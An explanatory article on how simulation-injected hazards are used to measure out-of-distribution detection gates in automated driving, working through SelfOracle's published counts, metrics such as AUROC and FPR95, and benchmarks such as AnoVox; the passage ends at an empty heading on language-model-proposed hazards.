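# How well simulation-injected unfamiliar scenarios measure out-of-distribution detection in automated driving

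## What is an out-of-distribution gate, and why is it tested in simulation?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) gate is a check in a car's driving software that measures, during driving, how far incoming sensor data departs from the software's training data. When the departure is large enough, the gate warns the driver, slows the car or hands over control. Data unlike a model's training data is called out-of-distribution, and data like it is called in-distribution. Developers and researchers often test these gates in simulation. They add an unfamiliar hazard to a simulated drive, record whether the gate flags it, and report the share of hazards flagged over many drives.

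A car with driver assistance, which steers and controls its speed while a person at the wheel supervises, turns into a street where firefighters are working. A hose full of pressurized water lies across its lane. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) includes this scene in a catalogue of 112 unusual driving situations, each with a right and a wrong response. The right response here is to stop short of the hose and wait for someone to wave the car through, and the wrong one is to mistake the hose for flat debris and drive over it. Section 21708 of the California Vehicle Code forbids driving over the hose unless something protects it.

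On 9 February 2023, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco crept towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water, and kept creeping after a police officer lit a flare in front of it, according to the local news site Mission Local. A car from Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, ran over a hose in use at a fire, according to *Incident 460* in the AI Incident Database.

### From sensor input to action

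When the camera in the car with driver assistance delivers a frame, the gate computes a novelty score, a number that should be low for ordinary traffic and high for anything strange. It then compares the score with a threshold that engineers set beforehand. If the score exceeds the threshold, the gate in this car sounds an alert, which may prompt the driver to look up, see the hose and brake.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) defines a gate that works pixel by pixel. A function s gives each pixel (i, j) of an image x a real number s(x)ᵢⱼ, and the gate marks the pixel as OOD when s(x)ᵢⱼ exceeds a threshold δ. With a good score, the gate would mark the pixels where the hose lies but not the asphalt. Other gates give the whole frame one score. With either kind, lowering δ catches more hoses but also raises more false alarms over puddles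 and shadows, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

The alert is only one possible action. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the full design of SMIRK, a small driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the combined confidence is high enough.

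SMIRK's gate works by withholding the brake. The reason, given in the team's hazard analysis, is that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there. The gate would be useless against the fire hose, because the anomaly detector runs only if the network mistakes the hose for a person.

### Unfamiliar to which model?

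Whether something is OOD depends on the model's training data. The two benchmarks that Shoeb and colleagues review count a road object as OOD if it falls outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street images. The SMIRK team treated ordinary cones and boxes as OOD. A hose may be OOD for one company's model but not for another's, if the second company has collected enough fire scenes. Bogdoll (2025) also points out in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* that developers can add a detected anomaly to the training data, after which it is no longer an anomaly.

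Input can depart from the training data in two broad ways. In **covariate shift**, familiar things appear in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a model trained on clear days may have to detect a pedestrian in thick fog or a lane marking under low winter sun. In **semantic shift**, the thing or its meaning is missing from the training data. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of over 200 dashcam videos with some clear examples, including kangaroos, wild boars and smoke on the roadway.

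Other cases of semantic shift contain no unfamiliar object. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, discuss Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights carried on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars were, in a sense, right to detect traffic lights, but the software lacked the context that made them irrelevant. Elhafsi and colleagues argue that even a perception model with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty could detect the sign on the billboard without treating it as OOD. The hose is a similar case, except that the danger is failing to react. A car can ignore a hose coiled on a fire engine but must stop for one lying across the lane.

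These differences matter for testing because a gate that detects fog well may still miss hoses. In *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner adopt a ranking of anomalies by level. The levels, from easiest to hardest to detect, are pixel, domain (such as weather), object, scene and scenario.

### How a gate scores novelty

The oldest method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If it is trained only on normal drives, it rebuilds normal images well and strange ones badly, so the **reconstruction error**, the difference between the original and the copy, can serve as the score. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder.

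A second family uses **distance in feature space**. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the score is the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a version for lidar, the laser sensor that measures depth. Its developers trained a network to place dry-weather scans inside a sphere and rainy ones outside it, and used each scan's distance from the centre as the score. On simulated test drives, the score's rank correlation with rain intensity reached 0.82.

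**Density** methods fit a probability model to the training data and treat an input as novel when the model gives it a low probability.

**Model uncertainty** comes from the driving software itself. Engineers can measure it by running several copies of a network, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and checking how much the answers disagree. In one system from *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on safe driving in simulation, the monitor gives equal weight to how evenly the planner rates its 32 best candidate paths and how narrow the margin is between the top two. But networks often give wrong answers to unfamiliar input with high confidence, as Shoeb and colleagues stress.

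The newest family of methods gives the scene to a **vision-language model**, which handles both images and text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has language models read a description of the scene, label it "Normal" or "Anomaly", and give a confidence score. *Vision and Language* (2026) uses a lighter method that computes how well each video frame matches phrases describing hazards and tracks this match over time.

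This last family of scores reflects what is odd or dangerous by general standards, because a vision-language model has learned from a huge range of text and images, surely including fire hoses. The other scores compare the scene with the car's own training data, or at least with what the car's model learned from it. A general standard may be closer to what a driver wants to know, but vision-language models are slow. In one run of the two-stage monitor that Adejumo and colleagues built, the median clip took 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 650 metres. They evaluated the monitor offline, on AI-generated clips, and do not present it as fit for real-time use. Some designs therefore start with a score that takes little compute. In the *AutoAgent0* system, a high uncertainty score triggers a request to a vision-language model, which chooses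 between driving on and stopping.

### Who acts on the alarm

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the human must keep supervising. Tesla says its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and Digital Trends has reported that California classes it as Level 2. From Level 3 up, the system is called an automated driving system (ADS) and does the whole driving task under the conditions it was designed for. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

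In a Level 2 car, the gate can alert the driver without identifying what is unfamiliar. The alert has to come early enough for the driver to react, and alerts have to be rare enough that the driver still pays attention to them. A driverless car has no one to alert, so it has to slow down, stop or follow some other fallback plan. If the gate can only stop the car, it will sometimes leave it somewhere dangerous or in the way. In the simulated drives of Elhafsi and colleagues, every one of the misleading signs and lights made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. Mission Local describes a Cruise car that stopped behind a fire engine in San Francisco and did not move, so firefighters had to leave their work and pound on its windows.

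ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines an **operational design domain** (ODD) as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". SMIRK's ODD covers only rural single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Developers specify an ODD, whereas OOD describes how an input relates to a model's training data. A fire hose on a dry city street at noon can be well within a robotaxi's ODD and still be OOD for its perception model.

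### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns dangerous behaviour in cars where nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that such behaviour occurs when a triggering condition exposes a functional insufficiency, such as a technical limit of the system. A perception model that cannot tell a hose from debris has a functional insufficiency, and a hose across the lane is the triggering condition. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), also used the term "functional insufficiency" in a letter to developers of driverless cars, to describe their vehicles' failure to detect emergency scenes and respond properly.

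The SOTIF standard sorts scenarios into four classes, according to whether developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). A hose coiled on a parked fire engine is a known scenario that is not hazardous, while a hose across the lane is hazardous and is known at least to teams that have read the reports from San Francisco. It is impossible to give examples of the two unknown classes, because describing a scenario makes it known.

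Developers following the standard try to shrink the hazardous classes, especially the unknown one. When testing reveals an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one, and the team can change the system to handle it. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires statistical evidence that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is low enough. The paper also notes that the size of a class represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common unknown hazard could therefore matter more than many rare ones.

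A gate targets the unknown hazardous class because the other remedies need a description of the hazard. Engineers can write a rule for fire hoses, or collect pictures of them, only if fire hoses have occurred to them. A novelty score, in principle, needs only a record of what is normal. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) follows this reasoning and identifies driving in environments unlike the training data as a major hazard in its own right.

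However, "unknown" and "OOD" don't always coincide, because "unknown" depends on what developers know and "OOD" on what a model has learned from. Any developer of driverless cars has heard about fire hoses by now, but a given model may have trained on very few examples of them. Conversely, a scenario that no developer has imagined may consist entirely of familiar parts, like the traffic lights on the truck, and get a low novelty score.

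### Why test in simulation?

The most obvious reason to test in simulation is that unfamiliar hazards are rare on the road. A test fleet could drive for months without meeting a charged fire hose across its lane, and AlShami and colleagues note that data on such hazards is very expensive to collect from cars in service. However, how often a fleet meets them depends on its size. NHTSA insists in its letter that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and Bogdoll expects unusual scenarios to turn up more often as fleets grow. Any particular combination, such as a hose across the lane at night, in rain, just past a bend, is still rare.

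Danger is another reason to test in simulation. Staging the scene on a real street would mean sending a car towards a fire crew's water supply without knowing whether it would respond safely. CBS News reported in *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco* that two driverless cars drove over fireworks on the Fourth of July and one of them caught fire.

Simulation also makes a test repeatable. The SMIRK team defined 38 scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with some other object, which anyone can run again after a change to the software. The team then ran near-copies with every numerical value shifted at random by up to 10%, to check that a success did not depend on one particular distance or speed.

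Finally, simulation gives exact labels. The simulator provides the position of an added object, such as a hose in the street, and the frame in which it comes into view, so nobody has to judge whether the gate fired in time. For the dashcam videos with the kangaroos, people had to mark by hand when each hazard became visible and when it became dangerous.

All four advantages depend on someone choosing the hazard. This is a problem because the gate is meant for unknown hazards, and a hazard that someone has already thought of is known in the terms of ISO 21448. The SMIRK team took its unfamiliar objects from the simulator's own catalogue: spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Elhafsi and colleagues placed an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train beside the car. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) edited fires, wrong-way vehicles and fallen cyclists into real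 driving scenes, inspired by a list of rare scenarios that Waymo had already compiled.

The people who build a gate may think of the same unfamiliar objects as the people who test it. Many detectors are trained on stand-ins for the unfamiliar, often everyday objects pasted into street scenes, and Shoeb and colleagues warn that such a detector may overfit to these examples and miss truly novel obstacles. If a gate flags every cone and elephant in a test library, it may be good at noticing unfamiliar things in general, or it may do well because the library resembles what its builders had in mind, and the detection rate would be the same in both cases.

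## How is a detection rate worked out from a simulated drive?

One experiment, now mostly of historical interest, shows each step from an injected hazard to a published detection rate. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a gate that checks images from a car's front camera and tries to warn of a crash several seconds ahead. Its main result is that SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road. The team also published the raw counts, so readers can recalculate the rate.

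### Seventy-two drives

The team used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, with lake, jungle and mountain tracks. Three neural networks drove the car. Each had learned to steer from recordings of a person driving the same tracks in good weather and could complete several laps in those conditions without trouble.

The injected hazards were bad weather and darkness, so the test covered only covariate shift. Each network drove each track under eight conditions: normal, rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and that cycle combined with each kind of weather. With three networks and three tracks, this made 72 drives, each two laps long. The effects rose and fell over 60 seconds. Rain, for example, ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, so a car could take the same bend in drizzle on one lap and in a downpour on the next.

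The simulator logged a **misbehaviour** whenever the car hit something or left the road, and then put the car back on the track, so a single drive could contain many misbehaviours.

### From image to threshold

SelfOracle's score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal driving, here the average squared difference between an image x and its copy x′:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

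Here W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel and channel. SelfOracle then averages the error over the last few frames, so that one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm. The main figures below are for the variational autoencoder, which had the highest detection rate of the several kinds of autoencoder the team tried.

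The team set the threshold using only images from normal driving. They fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long tail of high values, to the reconstruction errors from these images. They chose it because the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution if the error at each pixel roughly follows a normal distribution. In the paper's worked example, the best fit has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which puts the average error at 15/392, or about 0.038.

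Developers set the threshold at the value that the curve exceeds only as often as they are willing to accept false alarms. The threshold is about 0.065 for a target false alarm rate of 1% and about 0.056 for a target of 5%, so a fairly small change in the threshold changes the expected number of false alarms fivefold.

The actual false-alarm rate can be lower or higher than the target. With a 5% target, the variational autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows. Another version of SelfOracle, which used a recurrent network (an LSTM) to predict each frame from the ones before it, had the same target and raised none. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, one monitor with a 5% target had an actual false-alarm rate of 26.5%.

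### Which seconds count

A warning half a second before a crash is nearly useless, so Stocco and Calzana allowed time to react. They divided each recorded drive into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds, and set aside the last 50 frames before each misbehaviour, a little over four seconds, as a **reaction period** in which a driver or a backup system would have to act. The window just before the reaction period counts as dangerous. It runs from roughly seven to four and a half seconds before the misbehaviour.

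The detector scores a hit if it raises an alarm in that window and a miss if it doesn't. An alarm during the reaction period isn't counted, because it comes too late to help but is hardly false. The team also ignored the 60 frames after each misbehaviour, while the car was starting to drive again. The other windows without a misbehaviour count as normal, and any alarm in them is a false alarm.

These rules affect which misbehaviours count towards the rate. The team's dataset contains 765 misbehaviours, but the published counts cover only 526 dangerous windows. Most of the other misbehaviours probably came too soon after an earlier one for a full window to fit between them. If so, the 77% rate leaves out the stretches where the cars failed most often.

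### The published counts

With the 5% target, SelfOracle had 405 hits, 121 misses, 1,027 false alarms and 7,622 correct silences. The three basic rates follow directly:

- Detection rate: 405 / (405 + 121) = 77%
- False-alarm rate: 1,027 / (1,027 + 7,622) = 11.9%
- Precision, the share of alarms that are hits: 405 / (405 + 1,027) = 28%

The stricter threshold cuts the false alarms and loses many of the hits:

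| | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 405 | 294 |
| Misses | 121 | 232 |
| False alarms | 1,027 | 619 |
| Correct silences | 7,622 | 11,208 |
| Detection rate | 77% | 56% |
| False-alarm rate, drives with injected weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False-alarm rate, normal drives | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction wrongly pairs the 77% detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, which makes the gate look much better than it was. In the results table, the false-alarm rate is 4.6% at the threshold that gives 77% detection. At the stricter threshold, the false-alarm rate is below 1%, but the detection rate is 56%.

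The false-alarm rate is higher in the injected drives because their "normal" windows still contain rain, fog or darkness that the car happened to survive. (Whether an alarm about survivable fog is really false depends on whether the gate's job is to detect novelty or danger.)

The 11.9% also depends on how repeated alarms are counted. Stocco and Calzana assume that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure, so they leave out windows with further alarms right after it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many windows they dropped. One version of SelfOracle never raised an alarm at the stricter threshold, so it had no repeats to drop, and its row shows 16,242 normal windows in the same drives. The variational autoencoder's row shows only 8,649 at the 5% target. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeats, the autoencoder was in alarm in about 53% of normal windows.

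The rule makes sense for a car that pulls over at the first alarm, but the team scored the alarms afterwards, on recorded images, and the cars kept driving. If the gate was signalling an alarm for about half of the uneventful driving in bad weather, the 77% is less impressive, because an alarm that was on at random half the time would catch about half of the misbehaviours.

The same problem affects the claim that SelfOracle can warn of a crash up to six seconds ahead. When the team lengthened the reaction period, they were surprised that accuracy fell only slightly. They say this result "must be taken with care", because the injected weather changes smoothly and is present throughout the drive. SelfOracle may therefore have been responding to the rain when it raised an alarm six seconds before a crash.

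### What a driver would hear

An hour of driving contains 1,200 three-second windows. In ordinary sunshine, a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would give a driver about 55 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.2% would give about 2.4. The team leaves out repeats, so these are roughly counts of separate alarms, any of which could last several windows. Few drivers would tolerate the 4.6% setting for long, but the 0.2% setting misses 44% of the misbehaviours.

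Precision is the more worrying figure, because it depends on how common danger is. In the injected drives, danger was everywhere: about one counted window in 17 came before a misbehaviour. On a real road it is far rarer. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of windows that come before real danger, then

precision = D·p / (D·p + F·(1 − p))

The next table applies this formula to SelfOracle's rates, using the false-alarm rates from normal drives. The results are based on the generous assumption that the gate would detect real hazards as often as it detected simulated ones.

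| How often the car meets a hazard | Real alarms, 5% target | Real alarms, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 in 73 | 1 in 5 |
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 430 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 4,300 |

If a hazard comes once in 1,000 hours, a gate that detects 56% of hazards raises one real alarm in about 1,800 hours. For half of its alarms to be real, it can raise only one false alarm in that time. A test of T hours with no false alarms shows with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 3/T an hour. Showing that the gate meets this limit would therefore take about 5,400 hours of normal driving without a false alarm.

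Precision depends heavily on the mix of cases. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RiskMonitor, which predicts collisions from the driving network's internal signals and doesn't measure novelty as such. They set its threshold to catch half of the collisions. On real recordings, where about 8% of the planned paths came too close to another road user, its precision was 63%. In simulated emergencies, where half of the cases were collisions, it was 95%.

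The change in the mix is enough to explain the whole difference in precision, although the scenes differed in other ways too. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% for the real recordings, and a monitor with that rate would have a precision of 95% on a half-and-half mix. The higher precision in the simulator therefore doesn't show that the monitor works better there.

Xiong and colleagues also counted alarms by event. Even when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor missed about half of the collision episodes. They couldn't measure its performance at one false alarm an hour because their real recordings lasted only 50 minutes.

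### AUROC and FPR95

Many papers report **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random novel case scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

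SelfOracle's results show that detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. The variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.924 and the LSTM version had 0.915, but with the 5% target, the first detected 77% of misbehaviours and the second detected under 10%. The LSTM's scores ranked the windows well, but the fitted curve put the threshold much too high. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but developers may not find it because they have only normal driving to go on.

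The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector called ODIN on pictures of house numbers. ODIN was monitoring a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its AUROC was about 90%, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 51% of the house numbers. A threshold tuned on the house numbers would have cut the misses to 18.5% while raising false alarms to 18.5%. But a gate in use applies one threshold to every input, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that testers should never tune it on the novelties in the final test.

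AUROC also ignores rarity. If hazards became a thousand times rarer, the AUROC would stay the same while the precision collapsed.

**FPR95** is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel cases, so lower is better. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor agents trained by trial and error, uses this definition. A detector with a value near 0.95 is useless, because its alarm goes off about as often for normal cases as for novel ones. For one of the benchmark's nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the lower FPR95 also had the lower AUROC, so which detector was better depended on the measure.

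FPR95 is limited because testers need the novel cases to set its threshold. An FPR95 measured on fire hoses is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of those hoses. Developers can't set that threshold before they have examples of hoses, and the same threshold might catch far fewer fallen cyclists.

Papers also define FPR95 differently. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some reverse the measure by treating normal cases as the positive class. The threshold then accepts 95% of normal cases, and FPR95 is the share of novel cases wrongly accepted as normal. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, defines it this way. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) instead fixes false alarms at 5% and reports the share of novel cases detected. ODIN's result on the house numbers would be an FPR95 of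 51% by the welding paper's definition and a detection rate of 49% by the DCV-ROOD one.

Fixing the false-alarm rate first seems the most sensible of these for a car, since developers have plenty of normal driving data. But 5% is far too high, because with three-second windows it means 60 false alarms an hour.

### What counts as one case

Testers can count pixels, frames, windows, clips or whole drives, and the choice can change the rates greatly. For example, a gate that checks each pixel and wrongly marks 1% of normal ones would mark 20,000 pixels in every two-million-pixel frame. If one marked pixel were enough to sound the alarm, it would sound in every frame. The gate therefore needs another rule, such as a minimum size for the marked area, and its pixel rates alone don't show how often a driver would hear an alarm.

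Counting by window instead of by frame raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a gate flags 10% of the frames that show a hose and 1% of the frames that don't. If frames were independent, the gate would flag at least one frame in 96% of 30-frame windows with a hose and in 26% of those without. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real increases would be smaller, but both rates would still rise. Counting by whole drive raises them further. If SelfOracle raised an alarm in about half of the normal windows in bad weather, it must have raised at least one in nearly every injected drive, and a team that counted drives could have reported almost perfect detection.

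Scoring a monitor over whole runs causes another problem when failed runs last longer than successful ones. In the robot tests in *RESCUE*, all 262 failures were timeouts at 220 steps. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs. This fell to 0.637 after a correction for run length, so much of the monitor's apparent skill had come from the length of the failed runs.

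The unit also affects how much a rate can be trusted. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), where each case is one planned path, SelfOracle flagged 3 of 9 unsafe cases and 16 of 91 safe ones. With only nine unsafe cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Counting frames gives a much larger sample, but frames from the same street are not independent tests. Xiong and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenes from their set of 150, which gave a 95% interval of 41% to 88% around their precision of 63%. Stocco and Calzana give no such interval for SelfOracle, whose 526 dangerous windows came from 63 injected drives.

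### Two later tests on the same simulator

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) used the Udacity simulator again in *ThirdEye*, with a gate that examines the driving network's internal workings. For each camera image, the gate computes how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. This produces an attention map, which in normal driving tends to highlight the edges of the lane. One of the best versions of ThirdEye raises the alarm when these maps change quickly from one frame to the next.

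The team tested ThirdEye on 21 of SelfOracle's bad-weather drives, 30 drives in milder weather, and 20 drives in sunshine by deliberately damaged copies of the driving network. These drives produced 349 misbehaviours, about two thirds of them by the damaged networks. The test used one-second windows placed one, two or three seconds before each misbehaviour. On average, ThirdEye detected 99% of the misbehaviours with a precision of 44%, and SelfOracle detected 86% with a precision of 31%.

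SelfOracle's detection rate depends on how the frame scores in each window are combined. It detected 86% of misbehaviours when each window's score was the highest of its frame scores, but 61% when it was their average, as in the original experiment. The damaged networks account for much of the gap. They drove in sunshine, so the images looked familiar until the car was already leaving the road, which left little for a detector of unfamiliar images to find. With averaged scores, SelfOracle caught only 24% of these misbehaviours.

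In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the same three sets of drives to test model uncertainty. Their best gate used an ensemble, a set of copies of the driving network trained from different random starting points, and scored how much the copies disagreed about the steering angle. They also reran SelfOracle and ThirdEye.

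| Gate | Detection rate, 2022 | Precision, 2022 | Detection rate, 2024 | Precision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | – | – | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | – | – | 94% | 96% |

The ensembles did very well, and the smaller one needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. Both studies rank gates by F₃, a combined score that gives detection much more weight than precision. Of the two older gates, ThirdEye outscored SelfOracle 85 to 57 in 2022 but trailed it 66 to 75 in 2024.

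Grewal and colleagues attribute the change to the length of the windows. The earlier test had treated 15 frames as one second, although different machines had recorded the drives at different frame rates. The 2024 team worked out the true rate for each drive and counted 265 misbehaviours instead of 349. The team also tried five thresholds and reported each gate at its best one, which gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold than before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn against this kind of tuning on the test cases, and it probably inflates the results of every gate in the comparison, including the ensembles.

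The precision figures are hard to interpret in both studies. Each paper states in one place that the false alarms come from normal drives, and in another that the team measured precision in anomalous conditions. If the false alarms come from normal drives, they were counted over only three one-lap drives, which the teams had also used to set the thresholds. The ensemble of 50 had a target of 0.1% false alarms. With one-second windows, meeting this target exactly would still produce 3.6 false alarms an hour.

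## How are unfamiliar hazards put into a simulated drive?

Testers created the rain and fog in the SelfOracle and ThirdEye tests by changing a few simulator settings. To add an object such as a fire hose, they have to model it in 3D, edit it into a recorded street scene or create it with a video generator. Every method is unable to produce some kinds of novelty, which limits what the resulting detection rate covers.

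### Weather and light

When testers inject weather, they change how the simulator renders a scene and leave the road, the route and the traffic alone. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SDAC*, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Their normal set has 2,657 frames in clear sunshine. A second set has 396 frames in rain or fog, with the same four classes of road user (cars, motorcycles, bicycles and people). If a gate trained on the sunny frames flags many more of the rain and fog frames, the weather is the likely reason.

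Another of their sets lacks this clarity because it changes several things at once. Its frames show an overturned vehicle and a person lying in the road, but the weather also varies, and some frames include trucks and buses, which the normal set lacks. A gate that flags such a frame may have reacted to the fog, the bus or the accident, and a per-frame detection rate doesn't distinguish these causes.

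The label comes from the simulator's weather setting, which specifies the weather exactly but doesn't establish the point at which it becomes unfamiliar. SelfOracle's rain began at 100 particles a second, which a detector might barely distinguish from dry weather. Changing the weather or light also can't produce any semantic shift.

### Objects from an asset library

Testers can place 3D models from a simulator's asset library in a scene. Gong and colleagues used such a library to put boxes, traffic cones and similar obstacles on the road ahead of the car. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) introduced the largest such collection, which was built for CARLA. It has 178 types of object: 33 animals, 53 household items, 12 natural objects such as rocks, 9 large things that fall over, 4 large flying objects and 67 "special" ones, including Pokémon.

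The more important part of AnoVox is its definition of normal. Many earlier benchmarks counted anything outside the Cityscapes classes as an anomaly, whether or not the tested model had trained on it. AnoVox instead defines normality by the training data, and supplies training data that fit the definition. The definition has three parts:

- **The car itself:** one model of car (a 2020 Lincoln MKZ), its sensors and their positions, and the way it drives.
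- **The surroundings:** eight CARLA maps, at noon and at sunset, in weather from clear to hard rain.
- **The other road users:** the vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA's standard library, moving as CARLA's standard software moves them.

AnoVox counts anything outside its definition of normal as an anomaly. Hard rain is normal in AnoVox but an anomaly in SDAC, so a gate that ignores it would be right in AnoVox and wrong in SDAC.

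Each AnoVox drive lasts 20 seconds and has 200 frames. The car follows a set route, and an object such as a cow stands near the centre of the lane somewhere along it. The software turns every traffic light on the route green so that the car reaches the object in time. The object also blocks other cars, so the software removes some of them and reroutes others to prevent traffic jams. Rerouted cars drive slightly differently from the ones in the training data, which might cause a gate to raise an alarm, so they get separate labels that let testers leave them out of the scoring.

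The simulator exactly labels every pixel and lidar point that belongs to the object, but the number of novel frames depends on the sensor. In the drives with objects, the object is visible in 14.8% of camera frames, or about three seconds of each drive, and in 74.8% of lidar frames. The lidar probably captures it more often because it also covers the sides and rear.

When objects come from a library, the test can include only the hazards in that library. AnoVox can place a cow on eight maps in many kinds of weather, which gives many variants of one hazard class, but a hose can appear only if someone thinks to model one. Random placement also rarely creates misleading scenes, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck, so testers have to arrange them deliberately.

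In *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduce CARLA-OOD, a much smaller set of the same kind for testing detectors that combine camera and lidar. They placed 34 kinds of object at random positions in front of the car, in varied scenes and weather. They trained the detectors on a separate CARLA dataset with the same sensor setup, so a change of sensors couldn't make the test frames look novel. The set has only 245 samples, or about seven for each kind of object, which is enough for an overall score but not for a reliable detection rate on any one kind.

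### Scripted behaviour

Some hazards are familiar things moving in unfamiliar ways. To create them, testers script the movements of standard cars and pedestrians. Many use Scenic, a programming language for describing a range of scenes and how the road users in them behave over time. A tester writes the general situation once, and the software generates many specific versions of it.

In one of the SDAC scenarios, a bus stands in the next lane and hides a pedestrian, who then walks out in front of the car. The main parameters are the distance to the bus, the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and how close the car is when the pedestrian starts walking. Gong and colleagues searched these parameters for dangerous combinations. They scripted seven patterns in all, including sudden lane changes, cars that run a red light and a leading car that brakes hard.

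In *A Simulation-Based Benchmark for Behavioral Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shah, Lepird and colleagues (2021) also combined Scenic with CARLA to generate normal drives and four classes of anomaly. They point out that cars' behaviour can reveal a hazard that is hard to see. For example, if several cars swerve at the same spot, there may be broken glass on the road.

The script gives the exact moment when a pedestrian steps out or a car brakes, but it can't guarantee that the behaviour is novel, since cars brake suddenly every day. AnoVox scripts only one anomaly, a hard-braking car, because each one takes a lot of engineering. To make the braking novel, AnoVox removed every training drive in which another vehicle slowed sharply. Nobody could do this reliably with recordings from a large real fleet.

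Scripting is even harder in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what happens next. If the tested car slows down early, a pedestrian scripted to cross at a fixed time may cross well ahead of it, and the hazard never occurs. Rong, Zhang and colleagues at Waabi, a self-driving company, address this problem in *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026). They note that hand-written scripts give precise control but take too long to write in large numbers, while learned traffic models scale well but are hard to control in unusual situations. Their system turns a description in ordinary language into constraints and solves for a simulation that satisfies them.

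### Hazards proposed by a language model

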